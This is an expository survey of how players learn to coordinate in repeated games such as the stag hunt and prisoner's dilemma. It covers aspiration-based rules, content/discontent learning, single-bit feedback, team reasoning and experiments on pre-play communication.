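Unlike strict win-stay, lose-shift, this rule responds more strongly to larger wins, but players can still settle for a smaller one. In one of their examples, the payoffs are 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare alone, 1 for hunting hare together, and 0 for hunting stag alone. With an aspiration level of 0.5, hunting stag together gives a stimulus seven times as strong as hunting hare together. But once both players are certain to hunt hare, they get 1 every time and never change.

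Izquierdo and colleagues call such a state a self-reinforcing equilibrium. There is one for every outcome that gives both players more than they aspire to, so this game has two. If both players start by choosing at random, the pulls toward stag and hare cancel exactly on average, because hunting hare alone also gives a high payoff. Luck in the first few rounds then largely determines where they end up.

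At an aspiration level of 2, hunting stag together would be the only self-reinforcing equilibrium, and at 5 there would be none. This fits Macy and Flache's results, as *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* describes them. Players coordinated far more often when their aspirations allowed both good and bad outcomes, and other aspiration levels led to failures.

The learning rate determines how long players take to settle. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level of 2, mutual cooperation is the only self-reinforcing equilibrium, and fast learners soon reach it. Slow learners tend to spend a long time near a state in which each cooperates 37 percent of the time. Izquierdo and colleagues also found that a few mistakes can change these learners' behavior dramatically, so the equilibria of the error-free model may not predict how they play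 when mistakes occur.

### An aspiring player and an optimiser

The players so far have all learned in the same way, but Roy (2007), in *When Aspiring and Rational Agents Strive to Coordinate*, paired an aspiring player, whose aspirations evolve, with one who optimises for the next round only. In a common-interest game without mistakes, they could settle at either of the two equilibria. When the aspiring player alone made small mistakes, they were bound to coordinate on the better equilibrium in the long run, however fast its aspirations changed.

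The stag hunt shows how such a mistake can help. Suppose Ann aspires to 3, Ben always chooses the best reply to her last move, and both hunt hare. If Ann hunts stag by mistake, she gets 0, but Ben hunts stag in the next round. There is a 70 percent chance that Ann stays with stag in that round, and if she does, they reach the better outcome. If Ben also followed an aspiration, the same mistake would lead them there only about 20 percent of the time, because he would switch to stag only if disappointment happened to make him shift.

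Roy found that if the optimiser made the mistakes instead, the players coordinated on the better outcome most of the time only if aspirations adjusted quickly enough. Karandikar and colleagues needed slow adjustment for their result. The best speed therefore depends on the kind of partner a player has, and a player who sees only payoffs can't directly tell which kind that is.

Dziubiński and Roy (2007), in *Endogenous Selection of Aspiring and Rational rules in Coordination Games*, let members of a large population choose whether to be aspiring players or optimisers. Optimisers gave up a small part of their payoff to find out what others were doing, and players moved toward whichever rule had recently earned more. All aspiring players shared a fixed aspiration level. When this level was high, the population had two stable outcomes. In one, the optimisers disappeared and everybody played the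 better equilibrium. In the other, the optimisers survived and played the worse equilibrium, and only some of the aspiring players tried for the better one.

With a low aspiration level, the optimisers always disappeared, but this did not necessarily benefit the players using the aspiring rule. In the model's equations, once all the aspiring players have adopted the worse equilibrium, they stay there if they are satisfied with it.

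### Slow learners who make mistakes

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that two learners in a repeated stag hunt do better when they learn slowly and make mistakes. These learners have no aspiration level. They start by choosing at random, and after each round the probability of the move just made rises by

α × (1 − current probability) × (total earned from that move) / (rounds played × highest payoff).

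The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. Hare always gives the same payoff, so it reinforces itself whatever the partner does, while stag gives a payoff above zero only when both players choose it.

The study focuses on a game in which hunting stag together gives four times the payoff of hunting hare. With the highest learning rate and no mistakes, pairs ended up hunting stag in half of the 1,000 simulated runs and hare in the rest. If both players hunted stag in the first round (a one in four chance), each became certain to keep hunting it. A player who hunted hare instead became 62.5 percent likely to hunt it again, and a few such rounds could lead the pair to settle on hare.

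With α = 0.1, pairs ended up hunting stag about 90 percent of the time. A first success with stag raises its probability only from 50 to 55 percent, and a first hare raises the probability of hare only to about 51 percent, so the players keep trying both moves for longer and have more chances to hunt stag together. Having only one slow learner in a pair usually helped too.

Mistakes had a similar effect on fast learners. They learned to prefer stag most often when each player made the opposite of the intended move 20 to 30 percent of the time, and less often when mistakes were more frequent. For slow learners, almost any error rate up to 50 percent worked well.

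But the study measures the players' learned preference for stag, and mistakes continue to spoil hunts after the players have learned it. Suppose hare yields 1, stag yields 4 each when both hunt it, and every pair learns to prefer stag. If each player makes a mistake 30 percent of the time, they hunt stag together in only 49 percent of rounds and average 2.26 each. Fast learners without mistakes average 2.5, even though half of the pairs settle on hunting hare. Slow learners without mistakes average about 3.7. Slow learning is therefore the more convincing remedy, unless players can stop making mistakes once they have learned.

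The study compares its simulations with an experiment in which 45 pairs of people moved figures toward a stag or a hare on a screen. Nobody told them the payoffs, which again favoured stag by four to one. They hunted stag together in 56 percent of 5,186 rounds, hunted hare together in 27 percent and split up in the rest. This is encouraging but weak evidence for slow learning, because the participants could watch each other move and the simulated players could not. The game was also easier than the hunt that gives 4 against a certain 3, because the large reward made stag risk-dominant.

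### What the players give up

Adaptive aspirations work slowly. If each player's aspiration receives a jolt once in 1,000 rounds on average and half the jolts are upward, a pair waits an average of 1,000 rounds for a jolt that could help, and it may fail. Once the players reach stag, with η = 0.001, their aspirations take another 2,300 rounds to climb from 3 to 3.9. Until then, a mistaken move could return them to hare, and hare's payoff would barely disappoint them. Faster updating would shorten the climb, but it would also make the jolts less effective and the better outcome easier to lose.

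Aspirations can also be too high for the game. If two players aspire to 5 in the stag hunt, no outcome satisfies them, so they abandon even the best one. With a 10 percent chance of shifting for each point of shortfall, they spend a third of their time hunting stag together, a third hunting hare together and a third mismatched. They average 2.67, less than they would earn by always hunting hare together. Averaging eventually lowers their aspirations, but the slow updating that protects a good outcome also keeps them shifting for longer.

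A more serious weakness appears when a partner refuses to adapt. Suppose two people share a radio channel. If one transmits and the other waits, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both transmit or both wait, neither gets anything. Chasparis and colleagues show that players with adaptive aspirations get the better role equally often in symmetric coordination games, which would give each an average of 2.5 here.

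But if Ben transmits in every round, Ann gets 2 when she waits and 0 when she transmits. Her aspiration falls to 2, and she learns to count waiting as a win. An occasional jolt makes her try transmitting again, but she gets 0 and goes back to waiting. Ben keeps the better role because Ann's aspirations follow what she has received, and she cannot tell from her payoffs that a less stubborn partner would have let her transmit half the time.

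## Can players who see only their own payoffs find the best joint outcome?

Adaptive aspirations can sink to whatever a player is getting. Marden, Young and Pao proposed a rule with no aspiration level in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (2011; journal version 2014). Players who use it see only their own moves and payoffs and needn't know that anyone else is playing. In a broad class of games, they still spend most of their time in the long run at the outcome with the largest total payoff.

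The rule requires payoffs that are at least 0 and below 1, so other payoffs need rescaling first. Each player remembers a benchmark move, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. A small number ε controls how often players experiment and how hard they are to please. In each round:

1. A content player repeats the benchmark move, except that with probability ε^c the player experiments with a different one. The constant c is at least as large as the number of players, n.
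2. A discontent player chooses among all moves at random.
3. A content player who repeated the benchmark move and got the benchmark payoff again changes nothing.
4. In every other case, the latest move and its payoff u become the new benchmarks. The player is then content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

With ε = 0.01, a payoff of 0.9 satisfies a player 63 percent of the time, a payoff of 0.5 does so 10 percent of the time, and a payoff of 0 only 1 percent. Players use the benchmark payoff only to detect change. A content player may therefore become discontent when their payoff rises unexpectedly, and a player who has settled for 0 keeps repeating the same move as long as the payoff stays at 0.

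### Why the largest total wins

The theorem applies to interdependent games, in which any group that leaves someone out can change at least one outsider's payoff by changing its own moves, whatever moves the players are currently making. Marden and colleagues prove that in these games the stochastically stable states are exactly those in which everyone is content, the benchmark payoffs are the ones the benchmark moves produce, and the total payoff is as large as possible.

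The proof compares how hard it is to leave a settled outcome with how hard it is to enter one. A single experiment, which has a probability of order ε^c, can be enough to break up any settled outcome. It changes someone else's payoff, that player becomes discontent and starts moving at random, and the disturbance spreads until everybody is searching. To settle again, all n players have to accept their payoffs. If the total payoff is W, the probability of this is

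ε^(1−u₁) × ε^(1−u₂) × … × ε^(1−uₙ) = ε^(n−W).

All settled outcomes are about equally hard to leave, so the players spend most of their time at the one that is easiest to enter, which is the one with the largest W. The condition on c makes experiments rare enough that the players don't spend most of their time searching.

Marden and colleagues apply this to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 0. The two players' payoffs add up to 1 if both cooperate and 2/3 otherwise, so mutual cooperation is the only stochastically stable outcome, even though either player would gain by defecting. If the total were largest when one player exploited the other, the players would settle on that instead, and one of them would get the sucker's payoff.

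The theorem describes how the players divide their time when ε is very small. Menon and Baras later added the missing convergence guarantees in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality* (2013).

### The stag hunt at ε = 0.01

In one version of the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, the player hunting hare gets 2 and the player hunting stag gets 0. Dividing by 5 scales these payoffs to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Suppose Ann and Ben are both content with hare, and Ann experiments with stag. She gets 0 and becomes discontent with a probability of 99 percent. Ben's payoff drops from 0.6 to 0.4, which makes him discontent with a probability of 94 percent.

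Once both players are choosing at random, all four outcomes are equally likely to come up, but some are more likely to last. If both hunt stag, each accepts 40 percent of the time, so both accept 16 percent of the time. Both accept only 2.5 percent of the time if both hunt hare, and only 0.06 percent after a mismatch. One player may also accept a round or more before the other. Allowing for this, the search lasts about 15 rounds on average and ends on stag about 80 percent of the time. Over a long game, the players therefore spend about four fifths of their time hunting stag together.

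A smaller ε favors stag more strongly but makes experiments rarer. The table uses c = 2.

| ε | Both accept stag | Both accept hare | Average wait for an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 16% | 50 rounds |
| 0.01 | 16% | 2.5% | 5,000 rounds |
| 0.001 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 500,000 rounds |

Under win-stay, lose-shift with an aspiration level of 2, Ben would have ignored Ann's attempt. Here a change in his payoff is enough to make him respond, even if he doesn't want more than he has. He is also more likely to stop searching at a payoff of 4 than at 3, whereas win-stay, lose-shift treats all wins alike.

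The wait between experiments grows quickly with the number of players, because c has to grow too. With five players, c = 5 and ε = 0.01, an experiment occurs about once in 2 billion rounds.

### When nobody notices the experiment

If hare always pays 3, the stag hunt is no longer interdependent, because a hare hunter's payoff doesn't depend on the other player. Ann's experiment then leaves Ben content with 3, and she is likely to settle on hare again. To reach stag, Ben has to experiment too, either while Ann is still searching or after she has settled for 0. But when both are hunting stag, a single experiment still unsettles both of them, and each can settle on hare whatever the other does. Comparing the powers of ε as before shows that hare is now the only stochastically stable outcome. Small jolts to aspirations fail in this version of the hunt for a similar reason.

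In an example from Marden and colleagues, one player gets 1/2 from move A and 1/4 from move B, whatever the other does. The second player gets 1/4 if both choose A, 3/4 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing A is stochastically stable, with a total payoff of 3/4, although both choosing B would give 1. The first player sees only its own payoffs, so it cannot tell that the other would get more if both chose B.

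Random changes in payoffs cause the opposite problem, because players become discontent when nobody has moved. In *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances*, Ramesh, Schmitt and Lygeros (2018) let content players ignore any payoff change no larger than the biggest one that chance alone can cause. This requires stronger interdependence, with players able to affect each other's payoffs by more than that amount. If the weather could change payoffs in the stag hunt by one point, Ben might ignore the drop from 3 to 2 when Ann leaves hare.

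Their theorem also implies that the players settle on the moves with the largest total payoff under the most favorable disturbance, even if other moves have a larger average total. They could therefore choose a plan whose payoff is usually low but occasionally very high over a reliable one. Ramesh and colleagues still report promising results in simulations of freeway ramp control, where modelling the traffic and communicating between ramps are both difficult.

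### A generalised Pavlov

In *Pavlov Generalizes*, Abram Demski reads the content-discontent rule as an extension of Pavlov to other games. The main difference is that someone who knows the prisoner's dilemma has already decided which payoffs a Pavlov player should count as good. Content-discontent players don't know what payoffs they can reasonably expect, so they have to be picky, and they "thrash around" for a long time before they all become content together.

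Demski suggests that players who know what payoff is reasonable could become content as soon as they get it. A reasonable payoff is easy to work out in a symmetric game, but in other games it requires some idea of fairness. This change would make the rule faster and closer to ordinary Pavlov, but it would also let what Demski calls bullies make high payoffs seem impossible, so that others learn to accept low ones.

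In the shared radio channel, the choice of ε affects how long a bully must wait for the other player to give in. When the players choose differently, transmitting earns 3 and waiting earns 2. Two players who both follow the rule take the better role equally often and average about 2.5 each. Now suppose Ben transmits in every round while Ann follows the rule. With payoffs divided by 4, Ann gets 0.5 when she waits and 0 when she transmits. At ε = 0.01, she accepts these payoffs with probabilities of 10 and 1 percent, so she settles after about 18 rounds, usually on waiting, and Ben averages about 2.7 in the long run. At ε = 0.0001, she would take about 200 rounds to settle, and Ben would earn nothing in about half of them.

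So a pickier player is harder to exploit but slower to settle, which is the trade-off Demski describes. But a player who hardly ever settles gives others no reason to offer a good outcome, and they do better to treat the player's moves as noise. Demski therefore recommends a moderate ε in practice, even though the players will then sometimes settle for less than the best outcome.

### Players with interests of their own

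Marden and colleagues designed their rule for engineering problems such as running a wind farm. Each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it, and engineers want the farm to produce as much power as possible but can't calculate these effects precisely. They can install the rule on every turbine. People and firms choose their own rules and care about their own payoffs, so it isn't clear why they would follow one that can settle on an outcome where each of them would gain by changing.

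Shah and Marden (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* that this objection applies to every rule of the same kind. If a rule uses only a player's own moves and payoffs, and leads to the largest total payoff in every interdependent game when everyone follows it, then in some game a player can gain by switching to another rule.

The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Ann follows the same rule as Ben, but she first replaces her payoffs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with 0.9, 0.02 and 0.01. Both players then behave exactly as they would if these were her real payoffs.

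| Outcome | True total | Total with Ann's altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Ann defects, Ben cooperates | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Ann cooperates, Ben defects | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0.21 |

They settle on the outcome where Ann exploits Ben, which gives her 0.8 instead of 0.5. Ben can't detect the trick, because he sees only his own payoffs. If he altered his payoffs in the same way, the two outcomes with one defector would tie for the largest total. Each player would then average 0.4, less than if both used the rule honestly, so the choice of how to learn is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

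Ann may not need to alter her payoffs. Shah and Marden also consider players who accept a payoff u with probability ε^(b(1−u)), so a larger b makes a player harder to please. If Ann uses b = 1 and Ben uses b = 1/2, her payoffs count twice as much as his in the total the players maximise, and they again settle where she exploits him.

A merely faulty player can do as much damage. If Ann always cooperates, her payoff no longer affects what happens, and Ben learns to defect. If she moves at random in any interdependent game, the other players are discontent almost all the time. Shah and Marden prove that no rule based only on a player's own moves and payoffs can cope with such players in every interdependent game.

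### Settling only on equilibria

Pradelski and Young take more account of individual incentives in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (2010; journal version 2012). Their rule leads players to the Nash equilibrium with the largest total payoff if the game is interdependent and has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

A content player still experiments occasionally but adopts the new move only if it pays more, and a larger gain makes adoption more likely. If the experiment fails, the player returns to the old move and stays content. Players can also enter two other moods when someone else's move changes their payoff. A content player becomes watchful if the payoff drops and hopeful if it rises. A watchful player who gets a second low payoff in a row becomes discontent, while a hopeful player who gets a second high payoff in a row adopts a higher benchmark. Discontent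 players search at random, as before.

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by experimenting alone, and a one-round disturbance has no lasting effect, so leaving the equilibrium takes two experiments. Other outcomes are easier to leave because some player can gain by changing alone. The players settle on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and on stag in the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. If a game has no suitable equilibrium, they end up at an outcome that balances a high total payoff against a small temptation to deviate.

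Pradelski and Young illustrate this with a game in which each player gets 40 if both choose A and 50 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the player who chose A gets 30 and the other gets 10. The earlier models of rare mistakes would select A because it is risk-dominant, but under this rule only B is stochastically stable.

But the advantage is tiny unless ε is extremely small. In their example, two discontent players accept the result with probability ε^0.10 if both choose B and ε^0.12 if both choose A. At ε = 0.01, these probabilities are 63 and 58 percent. For the first to be ten times the second, ε would have to be 10⁻⁵⁰. Other acceptance probabilities would separate the equilibria more clearly, but the theorem's conditions keep the combined exponent below one half.

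The rule doesn't remove the incentive to cheat either. Pradelski and Young point out that multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant gives that player more weight. In a game with several equilibria, a player could therefore use inflated payoffs to favor the equilibrium they prefer.

### What one extra bit can do

Players who can't communicate must wait for an experiment to learn whether everyone else was content. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback*, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025) let players signal whether they are content. Everyone moves at random for a fixed number of rounds. After each round, a player with payoff u broadcasts a 1 with probability ε^(1−u) and a 0 otherwise. Whenever everyone broadcasts a 1, each player adds a point to the move they just made. After the last random round, each player commits to their highest-scoring move.

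The chance that everyone broadcasts a 1 is ε^(n−W), the same expression as in the original theorem. The bit lets players compare joint actions by counting the rounds in which everyone broadcasts a 1, instead of going through a long series of settlements and upheavals. In the stag hunt at ε = 0.01, a thousand rounds of exploration would produce about 40 such rounds for hunting stag together and six for hunting hare together, so the players would almost certainly commit to stag. Each player would earn about 1,750 fewer points by exploring than by hunting stag from the start. The method doesn't need interdependence, so it also works if hunting hare always earns 3 points.

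Kiremitci and colleagues measure regret, the total payoff that players lose by not making the best moves from the start. They prove that expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than the logarithm of T. Their formula for how long to explore is very conservative. For the stag hunt with ε = 0.01, it gives about 203,000 rounds of exploration in a game of a million rounds, and 466,000 in a game of a billion.

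The proof also requires that ε be small compared with the gap between the best and second-best totals, and that there be only one best outcome. To see why ties matter, suppose one of three campers has to keep watch while the other two sleep, and the total is the same whoever keeps watch. Each camper sleeps in about two thirds of the rounds that everyone endorses, so all three commit to sleeping. This can't happen if the players see one another's moves, because they can then count whole outcomes.

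In a randomly generated game with ten players and two moves each, Kiremitci and colleagues found that the original rule spent a negligible share of 10 billion rounds at the best outcome. Its average total payoff was about 11 percent below the maximum, even with the best ε they tried. Much of this follows from the rule's arithmetic. With c = 10 and ε = 0.1, the players experiment about once in a billion rounds, so they would see only about ten settled outcomes in that many rounds. At ε = 0.5 they experiment far more often, but they are only twice as likely to accept an outcome if its total is a full point higher.

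An earlier method by Menon and Baras kept the original moods but let players send these moods to each other as single bits. According to Kiremitci and colleagues, it replaces interdependence with a condition on who can affect or signal to whom. If Ann told Ben that she was discontent, he could start searching even though his own payoff from hare hadn't changed.

#### Choosing among equilibria, and unreliable links

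Players can also use the single bit to select an equilibrium. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), players keep the same strategy for a whole phase and estimate their payoff and the payoff their best alternative would have given. They can endorse the current strategies by broadcasting a 1 only if the difference is within their tolerance. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players with no tolerance can endorse only mutual defection. If each tolerates a loss of slightly more than 2, they can also endorse mutual cooperation, which is selected because it has the largest total payoff.

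This version covers stochastic games, in which the players' moves also affect the situation they face next. To estimate their alternatives, players must make some random moves within each phase, which adds a term proportional to T to the regret bound. The bound is therefore logarithmic except for a steady loss, which is small if the random moves are rare. The number of possible strategies also grows exponentially with the number of situations, so uniform exploration soon becomes impractical.

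Both methods assume that every bit reaches every player. Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, drop this assumption for ordinary repeated games. Players communicate only with their neighbors, over links that sometimes fail. They pass on tables of recent signals, each labeled with its phase, so a signal that misses one phase can arrive in a later one. The regret bound has the same form as before, but poorer connections require more exploration.

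The method was tested on a game with seven players, three moves each and three pure equilibria. Each link failed in 10 percent of phases. With tables covering five phases, the players did almost as well as they would have with perfect communication. With three phases, they learned more slowly but still reached the target. The equilibrium test ran for a million phases of 250 rounds each, in a game with only 2,187 possible outcomes.

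#### Can players trust the bit?

The bits work as intended only if players send them honestly. Kiremitci and colleagues note that a player can make their own payoff count for more in the total by using a smaller ε than the others. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, Ann could go further and broadcast a 1 only after she has exploited Ben. At ε = 0.01, Ben broadcasts a 1 after one percent of the rounds in which he gets 0. Only those rounds would score, so both players would commit to Ann's favorite outcome.

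The 2025 method partly protects Ben by letting players refuse to endorse any payoff at or below a minimum they choose. If he sets his minimum at 0.1, he never endorses being exploited, and the best outcome Ann can still get him to endorse is mutual cooperation.

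## What do communication and joint planning add?

Players who know all the payoffs don't need thousands of rounds of trial and error to learn that stag pays more than hare. But they still choose their moves separately, and even two people who want the same thing can end up with less of it than they could have.

### Two people and two buttons

A well-known example comes from the philosopher Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. If both push, the outcome is worth 10. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth 0. Both care only about this value.

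If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the value is 6. Either one pushing alone would have lowered it to 0, so each has done the best thing available given what the other did. If both had pushed, the value would have been 10, and each would again have done the best thing available. So we can know that each did the best thing available without knowing whether the result is 10 or 6. Regan therefore calls act-utilitarianism, the theory that judges acts in this way, indeterminate.

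Whiff and Poof are already unselfish, so making them less selfish would not help. The trouble comes from judging one person's act at a time while holding everyone else's fixed, as best-response players do in the stag hunt.

Some philosophers, including Peter Singer, have proposed crediting each participant with an equal share of what a group achieves. In Regan's counterexample, a project produces 50 units if at least 60 of 100 people join, and anyone who stays out produces 1 unit alone. If 59 others have joined, Jones's share for joining would be 50/60, or about 0.83 units. This is less than the 1 unit he would produce alone, so he stays out, and the 50 units are lost.

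J. L. Mackie thought that rational, well-informed people of goodwill would both push anyway, because they would know they were on the same side. Regan agrees that pushing is in some sense obvious, but not because of act-utilitarianism. If Poof doesn't push the button, for whatever reason, that theory requires Whiff not to push either.

Regan's own proposal prescribes a way of deciding as well as an act. Each person first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everybody else behaves. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, they push. If Poof is not, Whiff should make the best of it by not pushing, as the forum post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains.

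### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a similar idea, called team reasoning. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden list Regan and David Hodgson (1967) among its early proponents. In Bacharach's definition, quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, people who team reason work out the best feasible combination of actions for all the members of their team and then do their part in it.

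In Whiff and Poof's situation, an individual reasoner asks "What should I do?", and the answer depends on the other person, who faces the same difficulty. A team reasoner instead asks "What should we do?", and the answer is that both should push. According to *Testing team reasoning*, virtually everyone in the few experiments on such games chooses the better move.

This is weaker evidence for team reasoning than it may appear, because someone who expected the other player to toss a coin would also push, for an average of 5 instead of 3. The stag hunt in which hare always yields 3 is a better test, because a team reasoner hunts stag to get 4, while someone who expects a coin toss hunts hare. About 60 percent of participants in the pooled experiments described earlier hunted stag in the first round of this game, so neither account fits everybody.

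Team reasoning also differs from best-response reasoning in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. If the best plan for the pair is mutual cooperation, team reasoners cooperate even though each would gain by defecting. In the stag hunt, by contrast, they give up nothing by following the plan if the other player does too.

#### What if the other player doesn't reason this way?

That proviso is the main difficulty. If Ann hunts stag because she has evidence that Ben will, she is making her best reply to a prediction, and thinking of the two of them as a team adds nothing. Without such evidence, she needs some other reason to expect him to hunt stag. The philosopher A. S. Roth argues that if team reasoning is distinct from ordinary individual reasoning, its defenders need a notion of rational belief that does not rest on evidence.

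In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), Sugden replies by making the principle conditional. Each person can endorse acting as a team member provided they have assurance that the others endorse the same principle. He argues that such assurance can exist even if nobody is obliged to reason as a team.

Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, also defend a conditional claim, that choosing the best outcome for everyone can be rational for a player who identifies with the group. This leaves open whether a player has good reason to do so.

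Bacharach's version allows for uncertainty about who belongs to the team. Suppose Whiff and Poof each reason as team members with probability ω and otherwise leave the button alone. If team reasoners push, the expected value is

10ω² + 6(1 − ω)²,

which is more than 6 only if ω is above three quarters. At ω = 1/2 it is 4, so a careful team reasoner would choose the plan in which nobody pushes.

If the two players could first find out whether both reason as a team, they would push only when both do. The expected value would then be 6 + 4ω², which is 7 at ω = 1/2 and never below 6. Regan's first step, identifying who is willing to cooperate, therefore helps even people who already know the best plan.

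### Is "I will hunt stag" believable?

Asking is the simplest way to find out what someone will do, but the answer may be uninformative. Robert Aumann argued this in 1990 using a stag hunt in which each player gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0.

Suppose Ann has decided to hunt hare. She gets 8 if Ben hunts stag and 7 if he hunts hare, so she wants him to hunt stag. If she has decided to hunt stag, she also wants him to hunt stag. She will tell him "I will hunt stag" whichever she has decided, so her message gives him no information about her plans.

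Whether a player who plans to hunt hare has a reason to promise stag depends on how the payoff for hare changes with the other player's choice. In a stag hunt where hare pays 3 if both players hunt it and 2 if only one does, a hare hunter wants the other player to hunt hare too, and so has no reason to promise stag. If hare pays the same either way, a hare hunter gains nothing by falsely promising stag.

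Joseph Farrell found Aumann's argument compelling for players who decide on a move before they speak. But Ann might speak first and then decide. If she thinks Ben believes her, she expects him to hunt stag, so she does better by keeping her promise, which gives her 9 instead of 8. Economists call such a message self-committing. A message is self-signaling if the sender wants the other player to believe it only when it is true. Aumann's example fails this stricter standard.

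### What happens when people can send messages

In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested Aumann's argument with students at the University of Manchester. Participants played ten rounds, each with a different partner. In some sessions, both players announced their intended moves at the same time before playing, and the instructions made clear that they were free to play a different move.

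In both games, hunting stag together paid 1,000 points and hunting it alone paid nothing. Hunting hare always paid 800 in the first game. In the second, it paid 900 alone and 700 together, so Aumann's argument applied. People made similar choices in the two games when they couldn't send messages, and announced similar choices when they could. But when both players announced stag, both hunted it 93 percent of the time in the first game and only 25 percent in the second.

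Messages raised average earnings in the first game from about 684 points a round to 886. In the second game, messages lowered average earnings slightly, from 649 to 638. Some participants believed a promise that their partner then broke, and the share of rounds in which the two players chose differently rose from 27 to 47 percent.

A third game, in which hunting hare earned 700 points alone and 900 together, should have suited honest communication best. People mostly kept their agreements, but many used them to secure the second-best outcome. About half of all announcements were for hare, and pairs hunted stag together in only 19 percent of rounds. Clark and colleagues calculate that, given how others responded, announcing hare was the better choice whenever hunting hare together earned more than about 850 points.

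#### One message or two

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) obtained a much more favorable result in Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent a message, on paper, and then both chose their moves. Charness used three stag hunts in which a hare hunter wants the other player to hunt stag. One of them was Aumann's game with all the payoffs multiplied by ten.

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) reports an earlier experiment that used the game in which hare always pays 800. The table gives its results for the last 11 of 22 rounds, as Charness reports them, and the results of the other experiments for all ten rounds.

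| Experiment | What a hare hunter wants the other to hunt | Who sends a message | Both hunt stag, no messages | Both hunt stag, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | either | one player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | either | both | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | either | both | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | stag | both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | stag | one player | 13–21% | 84–88% |

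The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Hunting stag was equally risky in Clark and colleagues' second game and Charness's riskiest one, so risk doesn't explain the difference. In both, a player should hunt stag only if the other is at least 87.5 percent likely to do so. Lying was more tempting in Manchester, where a hare hunter gained 200 of a possible 1,000 points if the partner believed a promise to hunt stag, compared with 10 of 90 in Barcelona. Writing a promise by hand may also have made people take it more seriously.

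To test whether people simply felt bound by what they had written, Charness let them send the same kind of message in a prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time but kept only about one in ten of these promises. Their partners rarely believed them, and both players cooperated in two of 90 games. A promise to hunt stag is worth keeping if the other player believes it, but in a one-round prisoner's dilemma a player does better by defecting even when the promise is believed.

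The order of speaking and acting mattered too, as Farrell had suggested. In an early version of the study, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), some senders had to choose their move before writing the message. After a message promising stag, pairs hunted stag together 46 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when the message came first. Charness revised this part of the experiment for publication and again found behavior closer to what Aumann predicted.

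Letting both players speak can also create confusion. If only Ann announces that she will transmit on the shared radio channel, Ben does best by waiting. If both announce this at the same time, they still don't know who will give way. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) analyses a model in which people differ in how many steps they reason about each other. It finds that messages from both players raise payoffs in some games and lower them in others, and that even a message from one player sometimes lowers the average payoff.

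#### Larger groups

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested messages in groups of nine playing two games. Players in both games picked a number from 1 to 7. Payoffs depended on the median number in one game, which was described earlier, and on the lowest number in the other. Picking 7 paid $1.30 in both games if everyone did so, but in the lowest-number game it paid only 10 cents if even one player picked 1.

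Before each of the eight rounds, every player sent a number, and everyone saw how many players had sent each one.

| Game | Messages | Sessions in which most players ended on 7 | Average earnings (maximum $10.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | no | 2 of 8 | $8.76 |
| Median | yes | 7 of 8 | $9.75 |
| Lowest number | no | 0 of 4 | $4.44 |
| Lowest number | yes | 6 of 8 | $7.60 |

In the game where payoffs depended on the lowest number chosen, about 80 percent of players picked 7 in the first round whether or not they could send messages. Without messages, one low choice usually started a rapid decline. With messages, most groups avoided this decline, but two failed. One of them fell to the worst equilibrium, and its members earned $3.90 on average, less than in any session without messages. Many players in these two groups announced 7 and then picked a lower number.

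All of these groups could send messages from the first round. Blume and Ortmann leave open whether communication would still work if it were introduced after several rounds without it. That would test more directly whether communication helps players who have already settled on hare, since they would have to overcome their history of hunting hare as well as doubts about each other's promises.

### Agreeing to change together

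In the models by Newton and by Avrachenkov and Singh, players can meet and agree to change moves together, so they no longer depend on several people making the same mistake at once.

In the five-player stag hunt, satisfied win-stay, lose-shift players who made errors one percent of the time took 10 billion rounds on average to stop hunting hare. If all five instead meet to plan once every hundred rounds on average, they wait only a hundred rounds. They must all plan in the same round, because if each hunter is independently free to plan in one round out of a hundred, all five will be free together only once in 10 billion rounds.

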